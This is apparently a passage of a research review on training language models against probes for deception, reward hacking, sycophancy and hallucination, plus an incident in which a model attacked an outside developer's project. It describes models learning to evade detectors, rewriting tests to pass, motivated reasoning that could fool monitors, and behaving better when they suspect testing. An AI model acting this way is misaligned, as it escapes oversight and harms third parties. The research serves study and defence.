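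A deception probe has a greater advantage over random checks when lies are rare. In a dataset with 60,000 true and 60,000 false answers, a probe with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% sends 48,600 answers to the expensive raters. Checking that many at random would catch about 40% of the lies, more than the one third needed to make truth more rewarding than lying. Suppose instead that only 10% of the 120,000 answers are lies, and that a probe trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. Finding the 300 lies takes about 3,000 expensive labels, and reviewing the flagged answers takes 15,000 more. Using all 18,000 labels on random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so lying would be more rewarding.

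Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the reviews and giving every flagged answer a reward of −1. This mostly produced honest models when the probe caught between 80% and 90% of lies, but lying increased again above 90%. Catching that many lies requires a low threshold, at which the probe also flags many true answers. The model can then learn more from the labels about what triggers the probe, and even a truthful model gets more reward by evading it. These results are preliminary, and the increase came partly from a single run.

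### Evasion through the text

In this study, the probe scored each answer using the activations of the original Llama model, which processed the answer as if it had generated the text itself. That model's weights never changed, so the score depended only on the text. The trained model could lower the score by writing something different, but not by changing its own activations while writing the same text.

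The probe already had weaknesses of this kind before training. It did not rely on superficial wording alone, since it gave scores above 0.999 to a lie translated into Russian and to one in rhyming verse, but Cundy and Gleave wrote a false answer by hand that scored only 0.07. GRPO training generated and scored thousands of answers, any of which could have exposed a similar gap.

Reading a fixed copy leaves the original probe and model intact for later checks. However, the signal can still be lost, as happened with the model that lied in 93% of its answers.

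### Recommendations and limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a probe to label training data only if it catches more than 90% of lies of the relevant kind. They also advise training on fixed answers instead of answers the model generates, keeping a strong KL penalty towards a trusted, honest model, and monitoring the result with detectors that were not used for the labelling.

Each of these has a drawback. Methods like DPO usually give worse results than methods that learn from a model's own answers, so developers prefer the latter. Companies also use increasingly weak KL penalties when they train models to reason. And a probe may catch 90% of lies only when they resemble the lies in its training data. In the study, the probe's training pairs, the preference pairs and the test prompts all came from the same dataset. Natarajan and colleagues also found near-perfect probes under that condition.

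A formula replaced human raters, and its output depended only on whether an answer was true and whether the probe flagged it. Real raters also care about how useful an answer is. Cundy and Gleave started from a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and a model without that training might behave differently.

They also found no clear trend with size in models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all of which became mostly honest when the probe caught more than 90% of lies. The probe's AUROC rose with model size, from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters. But larger models might also learn to evade the probe from fewer examples, which could cancel out this improvement.

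### Penalising a probe for cheating on tests

Programming tasks allow a more exact test, because a computer can check whether the model has cheated. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) used them to study reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 992 programming problems with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO. Their scoring system had a deliberate flaw that let a solution replace the tests meant to check it.

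Nobody told the model about the flaw. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its solutions. It discovered the flaw within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it cheated on 79% of test problems.

The researchers then trained a probe on examples of honest and cheating solutions to similar problems, and it reached an AUROC of 0.99. They used the probe in two versions of training. In the penalty version, they subtracted the equivalent of the full reward for a correct solution whenever the probe flagged a solution. In the screening version, they dropped flagged solutions from training. They ran each version three times.

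The models trained with the penalty cheated on 0% of test problems, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. The result was worse with an artificial detector that had access to the right answer but gave the wrong verdict in 10% of cases, as one of three runs learned to cheat. One of three runs also learned to cheat when the probe was used for screening.

The artificial detector's failure comes from the same kind of sum as in the lying experiment. A solution that runs earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. If the detector catches 90% of cheating and cancels the 3, then cheating earns

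0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This is less than an honest attempt gets on average, but more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that fails, so cheating is still the better strategy on problems too hard for the model. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed that advantage, though larger penalties also do more harm when the detector flags an honest solution.

Models that learned to cheat showed signs of evading the detector. In those runs, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and the end of training, whether the detector was a probe or another language model. In runs where the model stayed honest, accuracy fell very little or rose slightly. In one probe-screened run where the model cheated, the solutions the probe missed differed in style from those it caught, but the researchers had too few runs to prove that the model was adapting to the detector.

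Three runs are also too few to trust the 0% figure. Even if 60% of such runs ended in cheating, all three would be clean about 6% of the time.

### Ten runs instead of three

A year later, the same researchers repeated the work in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), running every version ten times and for twice as many steps. This time, the models learned to cheat in most runs with a probe penalty, and they ended up slightly worse at programming than before training.

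The main probe was weaker than the earlier one. Wong and colleagues had trained it on general examples of deception instead of cheating on programming problems. Its AUROC was 0.84, and at the threshold they used, it flagged 51% of cheating solutions and about 10% of honest ones. When they trained a probe on examples of cheating on these problems, as in the earlier study, the penalty again suppressed cheating. The two studies therefore agree better than their main results suggest, and both fit Cundy and Gleave's finding that the probe has to catch most failures of the relevant kind.

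The kind of errors a detector made mattered as well as its accuracy. Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that gave the wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. With a real probe, a model can learn which solutions the probe tends to miss, just as the lying model had learned which lies would pass.

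These probes read the activations of the model being trained, so the model could evade them by changing its activations as well as its text. To tell the two apart, Wong and colleagues ran each solution through both the original and the trained model. If the probe misses a cheating solution even with the original model's activations, the text alone is enough to evade it. If the same text scores lower with the trained model's activations, training has shifted the activations.

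The text changed first, and the activations shifted only after cheating had become common. By the end of training, the probe score for the same text was 0.24 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe affected only the reward and no gradient passed through it, so keeping a probe out of the gradient is not guaranteed to preserve its signal. Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the model would have stopped the shift in activations from lowering the score, but changes in the text could still have lowered it.

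Some of the shift may not be evasion. A model that trains on thousands of its own cheating solutions could come to represent cheating as an ordinary way to solve a problem, which would also lower a deception probe's score. But the penalty seems to have contributed. The shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward, and it did not appear when Wong and colleagues screened out flagged solutions instead of penalizing them. Models trained with screening still learned to cheat through changes in the text.

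Even the probe trained on this task's own cheating lost some of its signal. Wong and colleagues had built it from three earlier training runs. When they repeated those runs with the same order of problems, the activations did not shift. With a new order, the probe's scores fell by 0.32, although the model did not start cheating. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have considered these runs a complete success, but the probe had become less useful for monitoring the model.

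Changing the penalty's strength involved a similar trade-off. Weak penalties failed to stop cheating. Stronger ones stopped it more often, but in the most extreme version, which doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Easier problems reduced cheating even without a detector. All unmonitored runs learned to cheat on the hardest set, but only 60% did on the easiest, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often on easier problems.

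Detectors of a similar kind can evidently share weaknesses, which complicates the advice to keep a separate detector for checking. When Wong and colleagues used another language model as the detector in training, its accuracy on the trained models' solutions fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models, which had played no part in training, fell by 30% to 34%.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, resembles the lies in Cundy and Gleave's experiment because raters often like it. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) placed a probe for sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest adjusted reward. With more comments to choose from, feedback chosen by the ordinary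 reward depended more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem, while feedback chosen by the adjusted reward depended less on it. GPT-4 judged the comments, so the probe didn't measure its own success. But the experiment didn't train the language model, and picking one of 32 comments gives far less opportunity to find the probe's errors than thousands of training steps do.

Wong and colleagues trained a model against a sycophancy probe in a simulated medical chat, where patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. The model earned half the usual reward for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. A simple penalty did not reduce sycophancy. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, and at its original threshold it flagged only 18% of sycophantic answers.

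The researchers then lowered the probe's threshold until it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers and 48% of the others, and screened out flagged answers instead of penalising them. They also replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. Sycophancy fell by about 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing, while medical accuracy fell by only about one point. The probe wrongly flagged nearly half of the acceptable answers, so this worked only because the model could learn from the rest.

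## Hallucination probes used as rewards

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Rewarding a model for avoiding hallucinations requires checking its claims, which is slow and expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes instead. The probes' scores were the main part of the reward, whereas in the deception experiments probes helped label answers or adjusted a reward that came from another source.

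Prasad and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and reported 58% fewer hallucinations when probes kept checking the model's answers after training. Without those checks, the reduction was 10%. The researchers work for Goodfire, which sells tools for examining and altering the insides of neural networks, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

### From a claim to a reward

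The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that ask for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. The original Gemma made about 64 checkable claims per answer, of which 17 or 18 were false.

First, a localization probe finds the factual claims in an answer. A classification probe then estimates how likely each claim is to be false and flags those that score at least 0.7. For each flagged claim, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to keep, retract or correct the claim and to write a short passage doing so. Two more probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, grade these replies by estimating the probability that each resolves the error. During training, the model wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

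In one test answer, the model wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. When the probe flagged this, the model added that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and that the reader should check the source. The Commission blocked the merger in 2019, so this counts as a successful retraction. To count as a successful correction, the model would also have had to replace the error with something true.

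The researchers trained the probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search. Gemini extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and checked each one twice. The researchers marked a claim as undecided if the two verdicts differed. Gemini also graded how the original Gemma handled its false claims. Gemma kept 39% of them, and only 15% of its corrections succeeded, compared with 69% of its retractions.

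After this labelling, training no longer needed web searches. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and that using Gemini as the grader would have cost about $344,000 in search fees alone.

Asking Gemma to grade its own replies would also have taken little compute, but it worked less well. In one test, the original model wrote 256 replies to each flagged claim. When the probes helped choose among them, the chosen reply resolved 34% of the real errors, compared with 22% when Gemma scored its own replies in writing. Its activations therefore contained information about the replies that its written scores did not reflect. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the work, suggests that earlier training may have rewarded confidently making things up, or that the parts of the network that check facts may be poorly connected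 to those that write the answer.

### Why calibration matters

A probe is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are false. AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

The order is enough for choosing the best of several corrections. But training also compares corrections with retractions, which different probes score. Leaving aside some limits and adjustments, the rewards are

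correction = estimated probability of success

retraction = 0.65 × estimated probability of success

Suppose a correction has a 30% chance of being right and a retraction has an 80% chance. With calibrated probes, the reward is 0.30 for the correction and 0.52 for the retraction, so the model learns to retract. If the correction probe gave such corrections a score of 0.60, the model would learn to guess at corrections instead, even if the probe still ranked all corrections in the right order.

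### The frozen copy and other safeguards

During training, the researchers ran the model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probes to the copy's activations. The model could therefore evade the probes only through the text it wrote, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. One of Cundy and Gleave's models had learned to do this.

Prasad and colleagues therefore added safeguards against evasion through the text. They kept the reward probes small, which limits how many accidental patterns a probe can learn from its training data. They also had the frozen Gemma score each reply for legibility and for staying on topic, and multiplied the probe's score by these scores. A vague or irrelevant reply received no reward, however highly the probe rated it, and an illegible one lost 0.2.

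The model also had less incentive to deceive than in Cundy and Gleave's experiment, where an undetected lie received twice the reward of the truth. Here, a false correction that the probe fails to detect receives no more reward than a true one with the same score. The KL penalty offered less protection, because after 192 of the 360 training steps the researchers replaced the reference model with the current model, so the penalty no longer kept the model close to the original.

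### What the 58% consists of

The paper's detailed results, averaged over three runs, show how the number of false claims fell.

| System | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model without the probes | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting errors that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

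The first 10 points are removal, because the model itself made fewer false claims. This was a side effect, since the reward applied only to replies about flagged claims, not to the original answers. The model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the improvement did not come from saying less. When Gemini compared the two models' answers to the same prompts, it picked the trained model's 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

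Another 35 points come from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer while the model is still writing. After questioning its own claim, the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, partly because some later errors would have built on the earlier one. The inserted text may also make the model more cautious, and the model made about 7% fewer claims in total.

The last 13 points come from errors that remain in the answer but are followed by a successful correction or retraction. There were about 3.1 of these per answer. The researchers subtracted 0.9 for true claims that the model wrongly changed.

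The untrained model also improved when it ran with the probes and inserted its own corrections. Its results work out to a reduction of about 31%, mostly because the inserted text affected later claims. The trained model reached about 57% under the same conditions with one reply per flag. Generating 32 replies and using the probes to help choose one added only about a point. Training therefore increased the reduction by about 26 points with the probes running, but by only 10 without them.

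A variant of the trained system that recorded corrections separately instead of inserting them also achieved 31%. About 21 of those percentage points came from the recorded corrections, so this variant needs the probes too. Most of the benefit comes from something closer to a run-time filter than to a repair of the model, although training made the model much better at responding to the filter.

Training on the same labels without a reward reduced hallucinations less. Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma directly on the graded replies and evaluated only one such run. Hallucinations fell by 39% with the probes running and essentially not at all without them.

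### Did the probes still work?

Goodfire wanted to keep using the probes after training, this time on the trained model's activations. The classification probe caught 62% of false claims in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's. The number it missed fell slightly, from 6.6 to 6.2 per answer. If training had only made hallucinations harder to detect, that number should have risen.

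Training put more direct pressure on the reward probes, because it maximised their scores. When they helped choose among 32 replies from the trained model, the chosen reply resolved about 55% of correctly flagged errors, whether the probes used the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. This shows that the activations had not shifted in a way that made the probes' rankings worse. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had learned to write text that misleads the probes, because such text would affect them equally with either set of activations.

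Gemini's grades address that possibility. The share of correctly flagged errors that a single reply resolved rose from 17% before training to 52% afterwards. Gemini did not supply the rewards during training, so its grades are a separate measurement. But it had labelled the data for the probes, so any consistent mistake it made could affect both the reward and the final result. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand to reduce this risk.

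### Admitting ignorance as an easy way out

This task may be unusually favourable, because a model that does not know the right answer can always say so. In the programming experiments, honest attempts at hard problems often failed, leaving cheating as the only way to earn the full reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a review on the forum LessWrong, similarly attributes the good result partly to how easily a model can learn to state what it knows and otherwise claim ignorance.

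The course of training supports this. After 60 steps, the model successfully retracted 50% of correctly flagged errors, up from 13%, and successfully corrected 3%, down from 4%. The researchers had planned for this with a reward penalty that grew whenever retractions made up more than 40% of replies. By step 96, successful retractions had fallen to 21% and successful corrections had risen to 10%. At the end of training, successful retractions were at 36% and successful corrections at 17%.

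Even some successful corrections resemble admissions of ignorance. In one medical answer, the model illustrated severe blood loss with an invented traffic accident at a particular motorway exit. Its correction replaced the accident with general causes such as internal bleeding, and Gemini counted the error as fixed.

Rewarding admissions of uncertainty can also reduce hallucinations without probes. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes TruthRL, a method that gives different rewards for correct answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty. The method significantly reduced hallucinations across several tasks. Part of Goodfire's success may therefore come from what it rewarded rather than from its use of probes.

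Training also made the model more likely to give up true claims that the probe had wrongly flagged. It kept more than a third of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. The reward rules describe no benefit for defending a true claim, and about 85% of flags were correct, so giving up every flagged claim was a good way to earn reward.

In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction derailed the rest of the text. When asked about the US Supreme Court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the model corrected a detail and later wrote that it knew of no such case. It then kept returning to the case and retracting what it had written.

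### Later tests and criticism

Goodfire has since reproduced the method on Silico, its platform for training models, according to the LessWrong review. This is not independent confirmation, because Goodfire was testing the method on a product it sells. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's chief technology officer, describes a research agent that costs $1,000 a month.

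Related experiments on other tasks have had mixed results. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) studied a small language model that solves arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe identified its correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found that choosing a robot's actions by a score based on its network's internal features raised the score without making the robot more successful.

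*Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* reports a better result from adding scores based on a model's internal features to a reward for correct answers. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 64% to 83%. The model was still rewarded for correct answers, so it had less to gain from raising the feature scores alone. Goodfire's training had no comparable check on whether the model's statements were true.

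In *Grokking in multi-probe DPO*, researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses in which the preferred one scored lower on two probes, one for hallucination and one for weak reasoning. They concluded that the model had learned something neither probe measured, and they recommend testing such models with newly trained probes.

Critics also question whether 360 training steps are enough to reveal evasion. *No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a critique of *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which studied training against deception probes, argues that using a probe only as a reward slows evasion without preventing it. Even if the probe missed just one lie in 10,000 responses, long training could find and reinforce such lies. Commenters objected that a reward changes what a model writes and does not directly push it to produce the same text with different activations. Goodfire's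 frozen copy strengthens that objection, but it does not stop a model from learning to write text that the probe misjudges.

Goodfire's training run gave the model many chances to exploit errors in the probes. It used about 11.8 million graded replies, 32,768 per step, so an exploitable error that occurred once in 10,000 replies would have appeared more than 1,000 times. Even so, it was easier for the model to retract and correct its claims than to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training could change this.

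## Hazards a model recognises but does not act on

In the hallucination experiments, the model was prompted to reconsider when a probe raised a flag. A more direct approach is to steer the activations towards the right answer while the model writes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. Their probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but their best correction fixed only a quarter of the hazards the model had missed.

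### Reported hazards and readable hazards

The test used 400 patient messages, of which 144 contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was instructed to identify any hazard in each message and recommend an action. A program then searched the replies for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this measure, the model reported 65 of the hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages.

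Linear probes trained on the model's activations did far better, with an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between knowledge and behaviour, but they calculate it by subtracting a true-positive rate (45.1%) from an AUROC (98.2%). The model's replies, treated as a yes-or-no detector, have an AUROC of about 0.65, which is a fairer comparison with the probes' 0.982.

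Part of the gap arose because the program that read the replies missed advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined version credited the model with 105 hazards (73%). Another 21 hazards concerned privacy, where a sensible reply might not recommend medical care. The probe also had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples what the physicians counted as a hazard, while the model had only a general instruction.

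### Two sources of messages

A physician wrote 200 of the messages, including 132 of the hazards. The other 200 came from real patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and contained only 12 hazards. A detector that used only the source of each message would therefore have an AUROC of 0.83. If it flagged every physician-written message as a hazard and no others, it would be right 80% of the time, compared with 70% for Qwen's replies. Basu and colleagues report no control for this and no separate AUROC for each source.

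Still, the source of the messages can't explain the whole result. The probe misordered fewer than 2% of all pairs of a hazard and a harmless message, and physicians wrote both messages in 24% of the pairs. Even if all the errors fell among those pairs, the probe's AUROC on physician-written messages would be about 0.92, compared with 0.57 for Qwen's replies. Only 6% of the pairs consist of two real messages, so the same calculation guarantees an AUROC of only about 0.70 for them.

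The probe's high AUROC doesn't establish that the model had judged any patient to be in danger. It was already 0.96 at the first layer, where activations mostly reflect individual words. The hazardous and harmless test cases may have been worded differently, and the probe may have learned that difference.

### Four attempts at correction

The first method used another model, Steerling-8B, in which part of the computation passes through 33,732 named medical concepts whose levels an engineer can set by hand. For each message, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts associated with the hazard and tried setting them to various levels.

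The second used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of many separate features. The researchers trained it on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then held the top 20 at the level typical of hazards the model had reported.

The other two methods, activation patching and the "truthfulness separator vector", are nearly the same. Both take the average activations for reported hazards, subtract the average for missed hazards, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a direction v, which the researchers added to the activations x of the latest token:

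x′ = x + α × v

Here α is the strength of the push. Patching did this at layer 22 and the separator vector at layer 23.

| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts, best setting | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
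| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting the hazard concepts worked no better than setting random ones, and the setting that worked best switched the hazard concepts off. Steerling's word selection was also partly random, so many of the changed verdicts may come just from generating a new reply.

The autoencoder changed no replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But doubling the features or using random ones had no effect either. This is surprising because an autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, which would normally change at least some text. A fault in the procedure would produce the same result.

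The separator vector had an effect at higher strengths. At strength 1 it did no better than a random direction, which fixed seven cases and broke seven. At strength 5 the vector had a net gain of ten cases, while a random direction fixed three and broke nine. At strength 10 the vector fixed 24% of the missed hazards and broke 6% of the correct detections, raising the number of reported hazards from 65 to 80. Reading the replies with the refined program had raised that number to 105 without changing the model.

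The 24% could be too low or too high as an estimate of what steering can do. The researchers tested no strength above 10, and stronger steering might have fixed more. But they built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, which may have inflated the result. They also do not report how steering affected the harmless messages. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care more often for everyone would also fix missed hazards, but it would cause more false alarms.

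### Readable and causal variables

A probe can read a variable that has no influence on the output. Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 1 for a hazard and 0 otherwise, and the second counts alarming words in the message. If the model recommends urgent care whenever the second exceeds 3, a probe on the first detects every hazard without false alarms, but changing the first never changes a reply. An engineer could change the second activation instead, or retrain the weights so that the reply depends on the first. Similarly, a probe could still read the background in the repaired bird classifiers after the last layer had largely stopped using it.

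In general, suppose that the reply depends on the activations only through their component along a direction u of length 1. Steering along v then changes that component by

α × (u·v)

If u and v have length 1, u·v is their cosine similarity. When it is 0.5, a push of strength 10 along v moves the relevant component by only 5, and when it is zero, no push along v changes that component.

Basu and colleagues did not measure u in the triage study, but they did compare their steering direction with the direction that separates hazards from harmless messages, and found a cosine similarity of 0.50. This overlap is substantial, since two random directions among Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically score within a few hundredths of zero. But if the model had missed hazards only because they registered as less hazardous, the two directions should have been much closer. Missed hazards apparently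 differed from reported ones in other ways, perhaps in their subject. Steerling, for instance, caught seven of nine paediatric emergencies but none of the ten hazards that involved reconciling a patient's medications.

The researchers never steered along the hazard direction itself, so they did not directly test whether the signal the probe detects could correct the replies. The autoencoder features came closest to such a test, but they had no effect at all, which is hard to interpret.

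### Where such gaps have narrowed

Basu and colleagues conclude that reading a model's internal states does not reliably allow engineers to correct it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) defend research on models' internals against this general doubt in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, though they don't discuss the triage study. They argue that the field should judge its methods by the decisions and repairs they make possible, and compare them with simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. These two often beat methods based on a model's internals on AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models.

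By that standard, the triage study leaves the main question open. It tested an added safety instruction only on Steerling and did not test fine-tuning, which its researchers name as a promising next step. Fine-tuning could make the reply depend on information the model already has, whereas steering can only use existing connections.

Orgad and colleagues list several interventions they consider successful, including editing specific weights to correct a behaviour, steering activations while a model runs, and removing backdoors by training a model while perturbing its activations. But they concede that such successes are a small part of the literature and that targeted repairs are not yet fully practical.

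Prasad and colleagues' hallucination experiment is a closer comparison, because training on probe scores narrowed a similar gap there. Steering also worked better against toxicity in the 4chan experiments, where it acted on 30 parts of the network at once, whereas the triage study changed one layer at a time.

A hospital could also leave the model unrepaired and send the messages that the triage probe flags to a nurse. Basu and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring. They did not try giving the model the probe's warning as text and asking it to look again.

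### The attack by Claude Mythos 5

A similar gap has appeared in a much more capable model, although the detector there was a direct question and not a probe. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to the software project of a developer who had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

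Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, each adding evidence that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about its situation.

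After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared to do so in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three runs concerning, but the prohibition seems to have affected the model's behaviour much more than evidence from which it could work out, when asked, that it should stop.

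The question may also produce a judgement the model would not otherwise have made. Across the models that attacked in these replays, written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of attacks. In the rest, there is no sign that the model considered the harm while it was working.

Mythos 5 also often argued, for poor reasons, that the developer was simulated. For example, it treated the developer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that the project was part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it because it helped models finish tasks. Such reasoning can also mislead a detector that reads it. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour because the reasoning made it look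 acceptable.

### Why a lower attack rate may not be a fix

The institute also ran models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in 0%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the drop. The models' written reasoning fits that explanation. The newer models mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5, when it held back, did so mainly because of practical obstacles.

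But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, that is, whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. If s is the share of runs in which a model suspects such a test, then

measured attack rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

A model that attacks in 60% of runs when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does, would have a measured rate of 1.2% if it recognised 98% of the tests. That is close to the newer models' results, although the model's behaviour outside tests might be no better than that of Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to alignment. Looking only at runs in which a model voices no suspicion would help, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

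Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never carried out an attack in the 100 challenges. But when the researchers replayed the July incident and placed them in the middle of it, the models often continued the attack, even in circumstances where they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never continued, and the researchers think its greater awareness of being tested may partly explain this.

Believing that the target is simulated can have the opposite effect, because an attack then seems harmless. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate against real targets could be lower. A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning mainly cited practical difficulty, so it might attack where doing so is easier.

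## What separates removing a behaviour from hiding it

Researchers could detect the failure in all eight cases, but their repairs ended very differently.

| Case | What the detector found | Use in the repair | Result of an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | Altered pictures | Rejecting suspicious inputs; adversarial training, the lasting repair, uses no detector | Stronger attacks defeated many detectors; the best adversarially trained models classify about 75% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly |
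| Backdoors | Prompts or images with a trigger | None for the sleeper agents; in image classifiers, reconstructed triggers became training examples | Brief retraining revived the image backdoors after all five existing repairs tested |
| Demographic attributes | Race, gender or age in activations | An adversary's gradient trained the encoder | New classifiers still recovered some of the information |
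| Spurious features | The background of a picture | Choosing balanced training images | Accuracy in the worst group rose by 18 points on new images |
| Toxicity | Toxic text | Filters on training data and outputs; preference training | People rated the filtered text less toxic; after preference training, a small change to GPT-2's weights restored the toxicity |
| Deception | False answers | Deciding which answers careful raters check | A separate judge found lies in 8% of one model's answers and 93% of another's |
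| Hallucination | False claims | Rewarding corrections and prompting them at run time | The model alone made 10% fewer false claims; with the probes running, the reduction was 58% |
| Unreported hazards | Dangerous patient messages | Steering activations | The best setting fixed 24% of the missed hazards |

The bird classifiers come closest to full removal, and the demographic encoders are a clear case of signal loss. Most of the others are mixed. The studies differ in model, task and measure, so comparing them can't prove what made a repair work. Cundy and Gleave provide better evidence on a few points because they varied the probe's sensitivity, the training method and the KL penalty separately.

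### What an undetected failure earns

Evasion is a smaller risk when an undetected failure brings no extra reward. In balanced bird images, the background no longer helped predict the label. In the hallucination experiment, a false correction that the probe missed received no more reward than a true one with the same score. By contrast, an undetected lie received twice the reward of telling the truth, and one model learned to tell lies that the probe missed.

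But other models became mostly honest under the same rewards, because their probe caught nearly all lies and left few successful ones to learn from. Failures can also persist without being rewarded. Safety training gave the sleeper agents no reward for keeping their backdoors. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their tweets so that race would not help with the task, but the encoder still stored it. An encoder probably stores more about an attribute that does help. They also examined DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A new classifier identified race from its activations with 84.7% accuracy, and they note that emoji use differs between groups.

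How easily the model can find a better behaviour also matters. A model that invents facts can learn to admit ignorance, and the bird classifiers could already recognise birds. In the programming experiments, more runs stayed honest when the problems were easier. But an easy alternative is not enough if the failure earns more reward, as in the lying experiment, where honesty was easy because the prompt contained all the facts.

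### How training reaches the detector

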